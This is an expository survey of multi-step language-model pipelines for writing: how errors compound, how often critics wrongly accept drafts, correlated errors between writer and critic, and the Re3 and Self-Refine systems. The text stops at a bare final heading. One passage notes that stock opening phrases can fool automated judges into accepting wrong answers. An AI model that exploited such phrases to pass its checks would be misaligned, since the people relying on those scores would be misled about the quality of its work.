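# Pipelines of Language Models as Writers, Critics and Editors, and Their Reliability

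## What a pipeline of models is and how errors add up in it

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Each use of the model is a call, in which it receives a prompt and returns an output. The prompt may contain instructions, documents and earlier drafts. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the next prompt contains it. Each model has a context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at one time. A pipeline of language models is a fixed arrangement of calls in which the output of one becomes input to another. Builders split work this way when the source material is too long for one call, or when they expect a second pass to remove faults left by the first. Each role in a pipeline is a component, and several components may be the same model with different prompts.

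### The roles, in one small example

Suppose a town librarian wants a 500-word report on whether the library should open on Sundays, and has forty pages of visitor counts and survey replies to base it on.

A summariser cuts the forty pages to one, and every later step relies on that page. This saves space and shortens the context, which helps because models become less reliable as their context grows, the starting point of *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026). However, later components don't receive anything the summary leaves out. If several survey respondents report that no bus runs on Sundays and the summary omits this, the report will omit it too.

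A planner turns the request and the summary into an outline, such as five paragraphs of a hundred words, each with its own topic. A writer, which many papers call the generator, produces the draft. A critic scores the draft or comments on it without changing it. For example, it might comment that Saturday visits are 410 in the second paragraph but 140 in the fourth. A critic that only judges a draft "correct" or "incorrect" is called a verifier, and it can be an ordinary program or a model. An editor then changes the draft.

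*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2024), describes the last three roles as patient, doctor and treatment. In its notation, the critic is a function of the request and the draft, and the editor is a function of the request, the draft and the critic's feedback. An editor with only those three inputs cannot tell whether 410 or 140 is the right number of visits.

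Before chatbots, machine translation researchers were already training models to repair the output of other translation systems, which they call automatic post-editing. Xia, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Deliberation Networks*, combined drafting and polishing in one neural network. Its first decoder writes a draft sentence, and its second writes the final version using the whole draft, including the words after its current position. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) applied the method to news, and *Deliberation Networks and How to Train Them* (2022) recounts its later spread to speech recognition. Both passes had to be trained for their roles, whereas large language models could be assigned a role with a prompt. Wu, Terry and Cai (2021), in *AI Chains*, were early in linking prompts into sequences. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language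 Model Cascades*, then defined a cascade generally as a probabilistic program whose random variables include strings sampled from a language model. Under this definition, a pipeline defines a probability distribution over all the texts it might produce, including intermediate ones, and a critic's approval is a condition on that distribution. Programming tools followed, including LangChain, a Python library listed in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), and more recently *PPDL* (2026), a language for writing such probabilistic programs directly.

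### Chain, draft-and-select, revision loop

In a chain every component runs once, in order. Summariser, planner and writer each do their part, and the draft is the report.

In a draft-and-select arrangement, the writer produces several reports from the same outline and the critic chooses among them without changing any. The critic may rank a batch and keep the best, or it may pass or fail each draft separately, with the writer producing a new draft after each failure. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses the word "verification" only for the pass-or-fail version, and the arithmetic below applies to that version.

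In a revision loop, the critic comments on the draft, the editor rewrites it, and the new version goes back to the critic until a stopping rule ends the process. One model can act as writer, critic and editor, as in the 2023 system Self-Refine. A revision can turn a correct draft into a wrong one, which can't happen in draft-and-select because the drafts are never changed.

Other layouts are possible. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) lists six, including branching, parallel work, central coordination and nested hierarchies. It classes revision as a chain if it stops when a critic judges the text good enough, because in production the process usually ends after one or two passes. It reserves the word "loop" for a process that runs until some outside check passes, such as a suite of software tests.

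That outside check matters more than the layout. In a closed loop, output returns as input with no new information from outside the models. The critic that flagged 410 and 140 could find the contradiction in a closed loop, but the models would not have the information to resolve it. If a script looks up the Saturday count in the librarian's spreadsheet and adds it to the editor's prompt, the loop has external feedback. Test results, measurements and human judgements also count. Dohan and colleagues made much the same distinction between repeated calls to a model and arrangements that include a calculator or a web browser.

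Under this definition, the loop stays closed even if a second model acts as the critic. But Pan and colleagues counted other models as external sources, so their overall finding needs some care. They found that self-correction without external feedback had mostly disappointing results and sometimes made answers worse, while external feedback worked better. They also noted that precise, readily available external feedback exists only for some tasks, such as arithmetic, database queries and code. A script can check the few numbers in the Sunday report, but not its many arguments.

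### Errors in a chain

Suppose a chain has $n$ steps, each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and a single failure spoils the result. The whole chain then succeeds with probability $p^n$. In a hypothetical chain of twenty steps that each succeed 98% of the time, this probability is $0.98^{20}$, or about 0.67, so about one result in three is bad.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps. A chain's chance of success falls to $s$ after roughly $\ln s / \ln p$ steps, where $p$ is the chance that each step succeeds. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the chain's chance of success falls to 50% after about 34 steps; at 99%, this takes about 69 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that a chain can manage, so small gains in accuracy per step matter more than they seem to.

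The same researchers then tested the formula's assumptions and found that accuracy per step fell as runs went on, although the formula treats it as constant. They used a deliberately simple task. The model had a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, and on each turn it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best in the comparison, Qwen3-32B answering without intermediate reasoning, had fewer than half its runs still free of errors by turn 15. Under the formula, that result would correspond to an accuracy of about 95% per step, well below what the first turn suggested.

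To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this tendency of a model to err more when its context contains its own past errors self-conditioning. Larger models showed it as well. Models that generate reasoning before each answer did not show it, and GPT-5 in that mode carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. A follow-up on the same family of Qwen models, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), found that inserted blocks of text disrupted work on the current item far less than they disrupted a counter that the model had to write down and read back at each step. This suggests that running totals,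 numbering and similar elements would be most at risk in a report pipeline.

Real chains can also do better than $p^n$, because a later step may repair an earlier fault or because the steps may fail on the same requests. If all twenty steps fail on the same 2% of difficult requests and succeed on everything else, the chain succeeds 98% of the time. Shared weaknesses are harmless in such a chain but very harmful when one step is meant to catch another's faults.

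### What a critic lets through

Take draft-and-select. The writer is right with probability $p$. The critic accepts right drafts at rate $a$ and wrong drafts at rate $f$, the false-accept rate. The share of accepted drafts that are right is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)f}$$

With $p=0.6$ and $a=0.9$, again as an illustration, the share of accepted drafts that are right is 0.87 if $f=0.2$. If $f=0.8$, it is 0.63, hardly better than the writer's 0.60 without a critic. More retries do not change either figure, because each new draft has the same odds and retrying stops once a draft passes. A pass from the critic multiplies the odds that a draft is right by $a/f$.

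In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) use the same quantity, which statisticians call precision, as the limit that accuracy approaches when resampling continues indefinitely. They call the difference between this limit and the writer's unaided accuracy the "verifier gain". Across 144 pairings of writer and critic, with up to ten attempts per problem, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well, and it was more accurate at ten attempts than at three.

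Measured values of $a$ and $f$ vary widely between critics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of published measurements, cites a language model that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives as a verifier on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. If these figures are the shares of wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected, the formula gives 0.79 for a writer who is right 60% of the time. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors of the three best small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. AceMath-7B-RM, a scoring model for mathematics, was much stricter. It accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, on tests where the wrong answers were artificial corruptions of right ones. The formula gives 0.98 for it, but the writer needs about 2.7 drafts per accepted answer instead of 1.6, so a strict critic is the better choice when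 drafts cost little.

Even a false-accept rate of about $f=0.8$ can occur in practice. *Checking the Checkers* reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false-accept rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Any process that searches for text a critic will accept may find such phrases by accident.

The formula assumes that all tasks are equally hard. In practice difficulty varies, and retries can then make accepted drafts less reliable. Suppose half the requests are easy (the writer is right 95% of the time) and half are hard (10%), with $a=0.9$ and $f=0.2$ for both. After one attempt, 83% of accepted drafts are right. With unlimited attempts, every request eventually gets an accepted draft, but only 66% of those are right, because the easy requests mostly pass early and the extra attempts go mostly to the hard ones. The pipeline delivers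 more right reports than it would with one attempt, but also many more wrong ones.

Stroebl and colleagues observed this with real programs. They drew 200 solutions per task from each of several models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used its standard tests as the verifier, then checked the solutions that passed against a much larger set of hidden tests. For the models they plotted, the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts. When they set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. Weaker models produced more false passes, so some could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The experiments cover only code, with tests written by people, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and holds in any field.

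### When writer and critic share a model

A critic's false-accept rate depends on which mistakes the writer makes, and a critic built from the same model as the writer is likely to miss those mistakes.

Suppose two models, a writer and a critic, are each right on 60% of a set of four-option questions. The critic answers each question itself and accepts the writer's answer if the two match. If their errors are independent, the critic accepts 60% of right answers. It accepts a wrong answer only when it also errs (40%) and picks the same wrong option (one time in three), so the false-accept rate $f$ is 0.13 and 87% of accepted answers are right. Now suppose the critic is still right on 60% of all questions, but errs on 80% of those the writer got wrong and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those errors. Then $f$ rises to 0.48, and 73% of accepted answers are right. If the critic is an exact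 copy that always gives the writer's answer, it accepts everything, and accuracy stays at 60%.

The 60% figure for matching wrong answers comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Matches were more common among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, where the increase was about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, models weaker than the grader received inflated marks because the wrong answers they shared with it counted as correct. Any tendency of models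 to prefer their own text would add to this effect.

Using a critic from another developer helps. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models across nine benchmarks and found the smallest gains when a model checked its own answers and the largest when it checked those of another model family. Among models checking their own answers or those of related models, the stronger problem-solvers had higher false-accept rates. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The two results are compatible because that study compares judges with each other, while Lu and colleagues compare a judge with a writer. One critic unlike the writer is useful, but five such critics provide much less evidence than five independent opinions would. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between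 two different kinds of judging system.

Suppose the Sunday report cites a study of library opening hours that does not exist. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well models spot false references like this. In one comparison of three models, the references invented by a language model were the hardest for all three, which caught between 66% and 73% of them. Two of the models missed the same thirty false references. Another similar model would probably have missed them too, but a search of a library catalogue might have caught them.

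### Judging must be easier than producing

When one model both writes and judges, a closed loop adds no facts. It can improve the result only if the model recognises a good answer more reliably than it produces one. The usual name for this difference is the generation-verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives a compact definition: draw several answers, let a verifier pick one, and the gap is positive if the pick is right more often than a single answer would be. Without a gap, whatever led to the wrong answer also leads to its acceptance, $a$ and $f$ come out about equal, and selection achieves nothing. (A critic built from a different model can help without being any better at judging than at producing, as the independent pair above did, because its errors fall elsewhere.)

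Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap. The most familiar is computational, as when checking a completed Sudoku takes far less work than solving one. The factual kind is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it. The aesthetic kind is the ability to prefer better prose than one can write, and it is hard to measure. The Sunday report involves all three, in its sums, its facts about the library and its readability, so a single score for the critic would mean little. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, which fits the computational case.

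Some models have little or no gap to exploit. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), small models such as Llama-2 7B gained nothing from judging their own answers under nearly every method, although they could answer a fair number of questions. Lu and colleagues found that recent reasoning models also gained very little from checking themselves, and suspect that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is weak evidence about what a model is doing, but if that explanation is right, a separate self-critic adds the least to today's most widely used models.

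For facts, the gap between what a model can confirm and what it can produce first widens and then narrows as the model sees a fact more often. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. With enough repetition, most models' ability to produce the facts caught up. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. A self-critic is therefore useful for moderately familiar facts, since it fails on obscure facts along with the writer, and the writer seldom needs it for well-known ones.

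A critic model can miss an error when a fact has changed. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but still confirmed the old one too. If the library changed its Saturday hours last year and the training data included both versions, a critic like this could approve a draft with either.

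## Re3: planning, drafting and editing long stories with one model

*Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that combined a planner, writer, critic and editor. It turned a premise of a few sentences into a story of 2,000 to 2,500 words without human help, when most story generators stopped after a paragraph or two. Nearly every component is a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, with a different prompt. Each prompt and its continuation had to fit into 1,024 tokens (word fragments, about 800 words in all), so halfway through a story the beginning no longer fit in the writer's prompt. Much of the design works around that limit. Yang and colleagues based the division of labour on how people write, a process psychologists have also modelled.

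### One premise through four modules

In one of their worked examples, a group of friends spend a summer selling environmentally friendly products door to door.

The Plan module prompts GPT-3 for a one-sentence setting, up to three characters and a numbered outline. Here it produced the town of Ridgefield, Connecticut, and three teenagers: Lila, who is passionate about the environment; Katarina, who is gentle; and Oliver, who is easy-going. In the outline, the three start their business, it succeeds and makes a lot of money, and they learn life lessons and grow closer. The program resamples the outline until it is a well-formed list of exactly three points, but it does not check the quality of the plan.

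The Draft module writes four passages for each outline point, twelve in all. For every passage the program assembles a new prompt from these parts, in this order:

- background from the plan, mainly character descriptions, that a retrieval model picks as relevant to the latest passage
- the outline points already covered, which stand in for the distant past
- a short summary of the last few passages, written by a smaller GPT-3
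- the current outline point
- the previous passage, word for word

The Rewrite module acts as a critic, choosing among drafts without revising them. GPT-3 produces ten continuations, and two small trained models score them. One was trained to distinguish the true next passage of a human-written story from a random one, and the other scores whether a passage fits the current outline point. Simple rules also reject continuations that repeat the prompt or slip into the first person. The best of the ten can still be poor. For the opening of the example, the winning continuation had Lila and Katarina moving into an apartment next to Oliver's and planning to make it environmentally friendly. It didn't mention a business, and it had girls of fourteen and fifteen setting up home together.

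The Edit module keeps a record of facts about each character. For Lila, it recorded from the plan that she was female, fourteen and a friend of Katarina. After each new passage, GPT-3 lists facts about a character three times, and the system keeps those on which at least two lists agree. It then turns them into attributes and values, and a separate model checks them for contradictions with the record. If a passage made Lila nineteen, the system should detect the contradiction, turn the recorded fact into an instruction and send it with the passage to a version of GPT-3 built for editing. But the record wrongly listed Lila's build as average, when the plan had given her average height and a slender build. Each attribute could also hold only one value, so a second friend would count as a contradiction.

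### What readers preferred, and what each module added

Yang and colleagues paid three crowd workers to compare each pair of stories written from the same premise. One baseline was plain GPT-3, which continued the story piece by piece from only the latest 768 tokens. The other was the same model fine-tuned on human-written stories. Yang and colleagues also tested versions of Re3 with one module removed. The table gives the percentage of stories that workers judged to have a coherent plot and to be faithful to the premise. Different workers judged each row, so only figures within a row are comparable.

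| Alternative to full Re3 | Coherent: Re3 / alternative | Faithful: Re3 / alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 60.0 / 45.7 | 64.0 / 44.0 |
| GPT-3 trained on stories | 60.0 / 48.7 | 65.3 / 49.3 |
| Re3 without Plan | 63.3 / 46.7 | 63.7 / 50.7 |
| Re3 without Rewrite | 56.0 / 42.3 | 63.3 / 42.7 |
| Re3 without Edit | 57.3 / 60.3 | 59.3 / 59.3 |

Planning and selection both made a clear difference. Workers detected no difference from editing, although it took the most work. An average story required about 450 model calls, about 360 of them to the smaller GPT-3, and most of those were for the Edit module. Workers did not find Re3's stories significantly more interesting than those of either baseline. They judged 83% of Re3's stories to be written by humans, but also 74% of plain GPT-3's.

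There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of these gains. First, the instructions told workers to read quickly or skim, and the workers hardly agreed with each other. In the comparison with plain GPT-3, their agreement was 0.07 on coherence and 0.05 on faithfulness, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one, so the direction of the result is believable. Second, the baseline's prompt lost the earliest text first, so it would no longer have included the premise after about a quarter of the story. The version without Plan generated its text in the same way, so some of the gain credited to planning may come from simply repeating the premise.

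Editing failed because of weaknesses in both the contradiction detector and the editing model. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues gave the detector character descriptions and story openings that either agreed or clashed. It scored a clashing pair above an agreeing one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The editing model could fix isolated details, but it handled larger changes poorly and sometimes made unrequested changes.

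The editor could not catch other errors because it only tracked characters. In one story, the outline has a betrayed wife take revenge by having her own affair, but the affair never happens. In another, Shannon travels to the 19th century and is supposed to fall in love with Jaxon, but he first appears as her friend Hannah's partner. That story later returns to the planned plot because the prompts keep including the outline.

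### How a mistake in the outline spreads

Repeating the plan in the prompts also repeats its mistakes. If the outline has three points and each gets four passages, the first point appears in all twelve prompts, as the instruction for the next passage in four and as an account of what has already happened in the other eight. The second point appears in eight prompts and the third in four.

The later modules can't catch such a mistake, because they use the plan as their standard. If an outline point is wrong, the relevance scorer scores continuations that follow it higher than those that avoid it. The Edit module starts its record from the plan's character descriptions, so it would change a sensible passage to match a wrong description. A bad outline is a single failure that affects every passage, unlike the independent failures the $p^n$ formula assumes. In the librarian's report, an outline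 that began with "Saturday visits are falling" would lead the model to spend every later paragraph explaining a fall that may not be in the visitor counts.

The story about Lila and her friends went wrong in a related way. The program moves to the next outline point after four passages, whether or not the story has reached it, and from then on lists the old point as a past event. A prompt near the end therefore described the business as having succeeded and made a lot of money, but the passage at the bottom of the same prompt had the three friends carrying unsold pictures and looking for buyers. Nothing in the prompt indicated which version was right. By then the business had also drifted from green products to painting. The running summaries repeated the change, and the retrieval model no longer selected the original premise as background.

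### Later designs

By 2024 models could read 100,000 tokens, but they still stopped writing at around 2,000 words, even when users asked for more. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced this limit to the length of the training examples. When they trained versions of one model on examples of at most 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, the longest outputs were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words respectively. They got around the limit with a pipeline called AgentWrite. GPT-4o first writes a plan with one line per paragraph, giving its main point and word count. It then writes the paragraphs one by one, each time with the whole plan and all the earlier text in the prompt. Larger context windows had made Re3's summaries and retrieval unnecessary.

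For requests of 4,000 to 20,000 words, AgentWrite raised GPT-4o's score for meeting the requested length from 5.6 to 86.8 out of 100. GPT-4o, judging its own work, rated quality over the whole test at 91.8 without AgentWrite and 91.6 with it. Coherence fell slightly, and some paragraphs repeated earlier ones. When Bai and colleagues had the model write the paragraphs in parallel, with the plan but not the preceding text, quality on the longest requests fell from 87.5 to 80.9, so a shared outline was not enough to maintain quality. The planner mainly made texts longer, and training could do that too. After training on 6,000 texts from AgentWrite, other models wrote more than 10,000 words in a single call.

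AgentWrite, like Re3, finalizes its plan before it starts writing. *Beyond Outlining* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed that restriction in a system called WriteHERE. WriteHERE treats the whole document as one task and splits it into smaller ones, labelling each as retrieval, reasoning or composition. Once a task is small enough, the system carries it out, and only then plans the tasks that depend on it. For the library report, it could look up the bus timetable, find no Sunday service, and then decide what to argue in the section on visitors. A bad early decision still affects whatever depends on it, but the rest of the outline is not yet fixed.

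*TreeWriter* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a person control of the outline. It stores a document as a tree in which each higher entry outlines the entries below it. A model can write text from the outline or rewrite the outline to match the text, which keeps the two from drifting apart as they did in Re3. The user sees every proposed change next to the original before accepting it. Twelve students who tried both TreeWriter and Google Docs with Gemini rated their control over edits at 5.0 out of 7 in TreeWriter and 3.75 in Google Docs. In the drafting task, TreeWriter's lead in exploring and developing ideas remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One student noticed that the model had turned a point about plagiarism into one about cheating, but many participants accepted suggestions with little inspection, so a human reviewer may not catch a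 bad outline. The ratings also measure the experience of writing, not the quality of the finished documents.

In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single model to do its own planning. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for its outputs rather than examples to copy. The model, based on Qwen2.5-32B, outlines and reviews the piece in a block of reasoning before writing the final text. The rewards covered length, writing quality and format. During training, the reasoning grew longer and then levelled off. Wu and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point, extra reasoning amounts to drafting whole paragraphs in advance, which uses up the context window for little gain.

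### Does a separate planner still help?

The most direct evidence comes from story experiments by Xiong and colleagues. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 2,000-word stories using several methods, and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the stories in pairs. The scores below rank the methods within each column, with higher scores being better. Agents' Room is an earlier system in which four planning components prepare a fixed plan for five writing components.

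| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Agents' Room | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| WriteHERE, whole plan made in one step | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| WriteHERE, plan made during writing | 2.14 | 2.85 |

Every kind of plan beat no plan, and the plan that could change did best, but only when its tasks were labeled. Without the labels, planning during writing scored 0.72 and 0.51, below a plan made in one step. In a separate comparison on 60 prompts, WriteHERE's advantage over Agents' Room grew as the requested length rose from 2,000 to 8,000 words.

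These are large differences, but a model judged all of them. In its developers' tests, the judging method had a correlation of 0.62 with human verdicts. The planned versions also used many more model calls than the single call they were compared with, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Both writing models date from 2024, but Xiong and colleagues also reported a gain for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on research reports. With planning, its reports scored between 4.88 and 4.97 out of 5, which left little room on the scale to measure further improvement.

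The results of Wu and colleagues are more relevant to a model that reasons before it answers, but they are mixed. They trained one version of their model to reason first and another to answer directly. On their own benchmark, where a judge compares texts in pairs, the reasoning version had an Elo rating (the system used to rank chess players) of 1221, and the direct version had 668. Under the usual Elo formula, the reasoning version would win about 96% of head-to-head comparisons. On WritingBench, where a judge marks each text separately, the reasoning version scored 8.12 out of 10 and the direct version scored 8.04. Pairwise comparisons can turn a small but consistent advantage into a lopsided result. The judge on the first benchmark was also Qwen2.5-72B, the model from which Wu and colleagues had built their reward for writing quality, so the training may have favoured writing that this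 judge rates highly. Human raters preferred the finished system to two larger models, but they did not compare the versions with and without reasoning.

This evidence supports planning more than it supports using a separate planner. Neither group compared a plan made within a model's reasoning with a plan from a separate call to the same model, at equal cost and with human readers. Without such a test, the best argument for a separate outline is that someone can read and correct it before it reaches every later prompt. This practical argument also applies to planners in software projects.

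## Self-Refine: one model as writer, critic and editor

Editing was the weakest part of Re3, partly because its critic looked only for contradictions in a list of facts about characters. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) lets the critic comment on anything and doesn't use Re3's trained scoring models. A single model writes a draft, criticises it in ordinary sentences and revises it, with a different prompt for each role.

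### Draft, comment, revise

One of their examples starts with a request for code that adds up the numbers from 1 to N.

1. The writer's prompt contains the request and a few examples of the task. The model's draft adds the numbers one at a time.
2. The critic's prompt contains the request, the draft and some examples of useful comments, which point to a particular passage and propose a change. Here the model comments that the code is slow and that the formula $n(n+1)/2$ would be better.
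3. The editor's prompt contains the request, the draft and the comment. The model rewrites the code to use the formula.
4. The new version goes back to the critic. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, at most four in these experiments, or earlier if the comment contains a stopping signal such as a high enough score. The last version is the result.

From the second round on, the editor's prompt also contains every earlier version and comment, so the model can avoid repeating mistakes.

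The comments matter more for some tasks than for others. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a text to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with general ones and 0 with none. When it had to speed up programs, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Most of the improvement came early. Averaged over three models, the score for speeding up programs rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, then to 27.9 in the second and 28.8 in the third.

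### Large gains, except in mathematics

Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Task | What the score counts | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | Preferred outputs | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | Preferred outputs | 25.4 | 74.6 |
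| Inventing acronyms | Preferred outputs | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Speeding up code | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Writing with 20–30 given concepts | Concepts included | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Solving maths problems | Correct answers | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The average combines scores that measure different things. In the dialogue task, the first draft won 25.4% of comparisons and the revision won 74.6%, so a "gain" of 49 points means that the revision won about three times in four. GPT-4 also replaced human judges in some comparisons. Still, when ChatGPT wrote four separate outputs without revising any, people preferred the Self-Refine output to all four, so more attempts alone do not explain the preference for revised text.

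The loop barely improved any of the models' answers in mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good for 94% of the answers, although only 74.8% of its first answers were right, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. The gain rose to more than five points when the model was given outside information about whether its answer was wrong.

Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics. The critic caused most of the failures. Its comment proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and pointed to the wrong place in 33%. In the remaining 6%, the editor mishandled a good comment.

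### Feedback from tests and tools

Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues published in the same year, adds a memory. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt. The judgment that an attempt failed can come from outside the model, as it did on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, where it came from the answer key. Huang, Chen and colleagues reran this experiment on the same 100 questions in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). When the answer key was used to decide when to stop, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 49% to 59%. When the model had to decide for itself, its accuracy stayed at 49% after one round and fell to 43% after two. In programming, tests can show that an attempt failed without anyone knowing the solution, and the error messages also indicate what to change.

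In CRITIC (Gou and colleagues, 2023), the model checks its draft with tools such as a search engine or a calculator before revising it. The model still writes the criticism, but can base it on what the tools return. According to Huang and Zhou's summary, criticism based on tools consistently outperformed pure self-criticism.

### Reruns without the answer key

Huang and colleagues suspected that the answer key also explained the gains in other work. Some earlier experiments had stopped revising as soon as an answer was correct, so revision could never spoil a right answer. They repeated these experiments with and without the answer key on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

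| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Random guessing, which requires no ability to self-correct, could account for most of the rise to 89.7%. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options. A program that picked an untried option at random whenever its answer didn't match the key would go from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds.

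How far accuracy fell depended on the wording of the critic's prompt. Llama-2 dropped from 62.0% to 43.5% on GSM8K when prompted to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when prompted to verify whether the answer was correct. A second round lowered accuracy to 41.5% even with the milder verification prompt. Later critic prompts are stricter about evidence. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), for example, instructs the model to flag an error only if it can identify a specific factual or logical mistake.

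One of the gains in *Self-Refine* came from an unclear prompt. In the task with 20–30 given concepts, the writer's prompt did not clearly require the text to include all of them, but the critic checked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the writer's prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the concepts in a single call, compared with 67.0% for the original loop in seven calls. Revising these better drafts reduced the figure to 75.1%. This objection applies to one of the seven tasks, and they accepted that revision might still help with things like style, where a model can judge its own output more accurately.

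They also argued that a loop should have to outperform other methods that use the same number of model calls. On GSM8K, three copies of a model that debated their answers reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed this literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). They found that correction worked with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale training. A prompted model's comments on its own output helped only in tasks unusually suited to self-correction, such as those where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

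### Repairs against damage

A small model with two rates explains how a loop can repair many answers and still do harm. Suppose that each round repairs a wrong answer with probability $c$ and spoils a right one with probability $d$. If $p_t$ is the accuracy after $t$ rounds, then

$$p_{t+1} = p_t(1-d) + (1-p_t)c$$

Take 1,000 answers of which 750 are right, with $c=0.2$ and $d=0.1$. The first round repairs 50 of the 250 wrong answers but spoils 75 of the right ones, so accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.725. The second round repairs 55 and spoils about 72, which leaves 0.708. The losses shrink as fewer right answers remain, and accuracy settles where repairs and damage are equal:

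$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+d} = \frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 0.667$$

The starting accuracy does not affect this limit. A writer that started at 0.5 would rise towards 0.667 with the same rates, so the same loop can raise a weak model's accuracy and lower a strong one's.

A round helps only if $c/d$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$. In the example $c/d$ is 2, but it would have to be more than 3 at an accuracy of 0.75 and, as Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption*, more than 19 at 0.95. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same argument about strong models, which have many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to repair. GPT-4's first round on GSM8K, for example, reduced its right answers from 191 to 183 out of 200. Since only 9 answers were wrong at the start, Reitich calculates that the round spoiled between 8 and 17 and repaired at most 9.

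Several groups arrived at this model at about the same time. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies it to each question separately, and *MarkovScale* (2026) uses it to work out when further rounds are worthwhile. Liu and Meng (2026) call $c$ the error correction rate and $d$ the error introduction rate. Reitich says their experiments include proprietary systems that his did not.

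The two rates also connect to the critic's acceptance rates, $a$ for right drafts and $f$ for wrong ones. Suppose that the editor changes only the drafts the critic rejects. Let $r$ be the chance that the editor repairs a rejected wrong draft, and $s$ the chance that it spoils a rejected right one. For a single round,

$$c=(1-f)\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad d=(1-a)\,s$$

An answer key used as the critic has $a=1$ and $f=0$, so $d$ is zero and revision can only help. In the maths task, ChatGPT as critic passed nearly every answer, so both rates were close to zero and accuracy barely moved.

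### What newer models do

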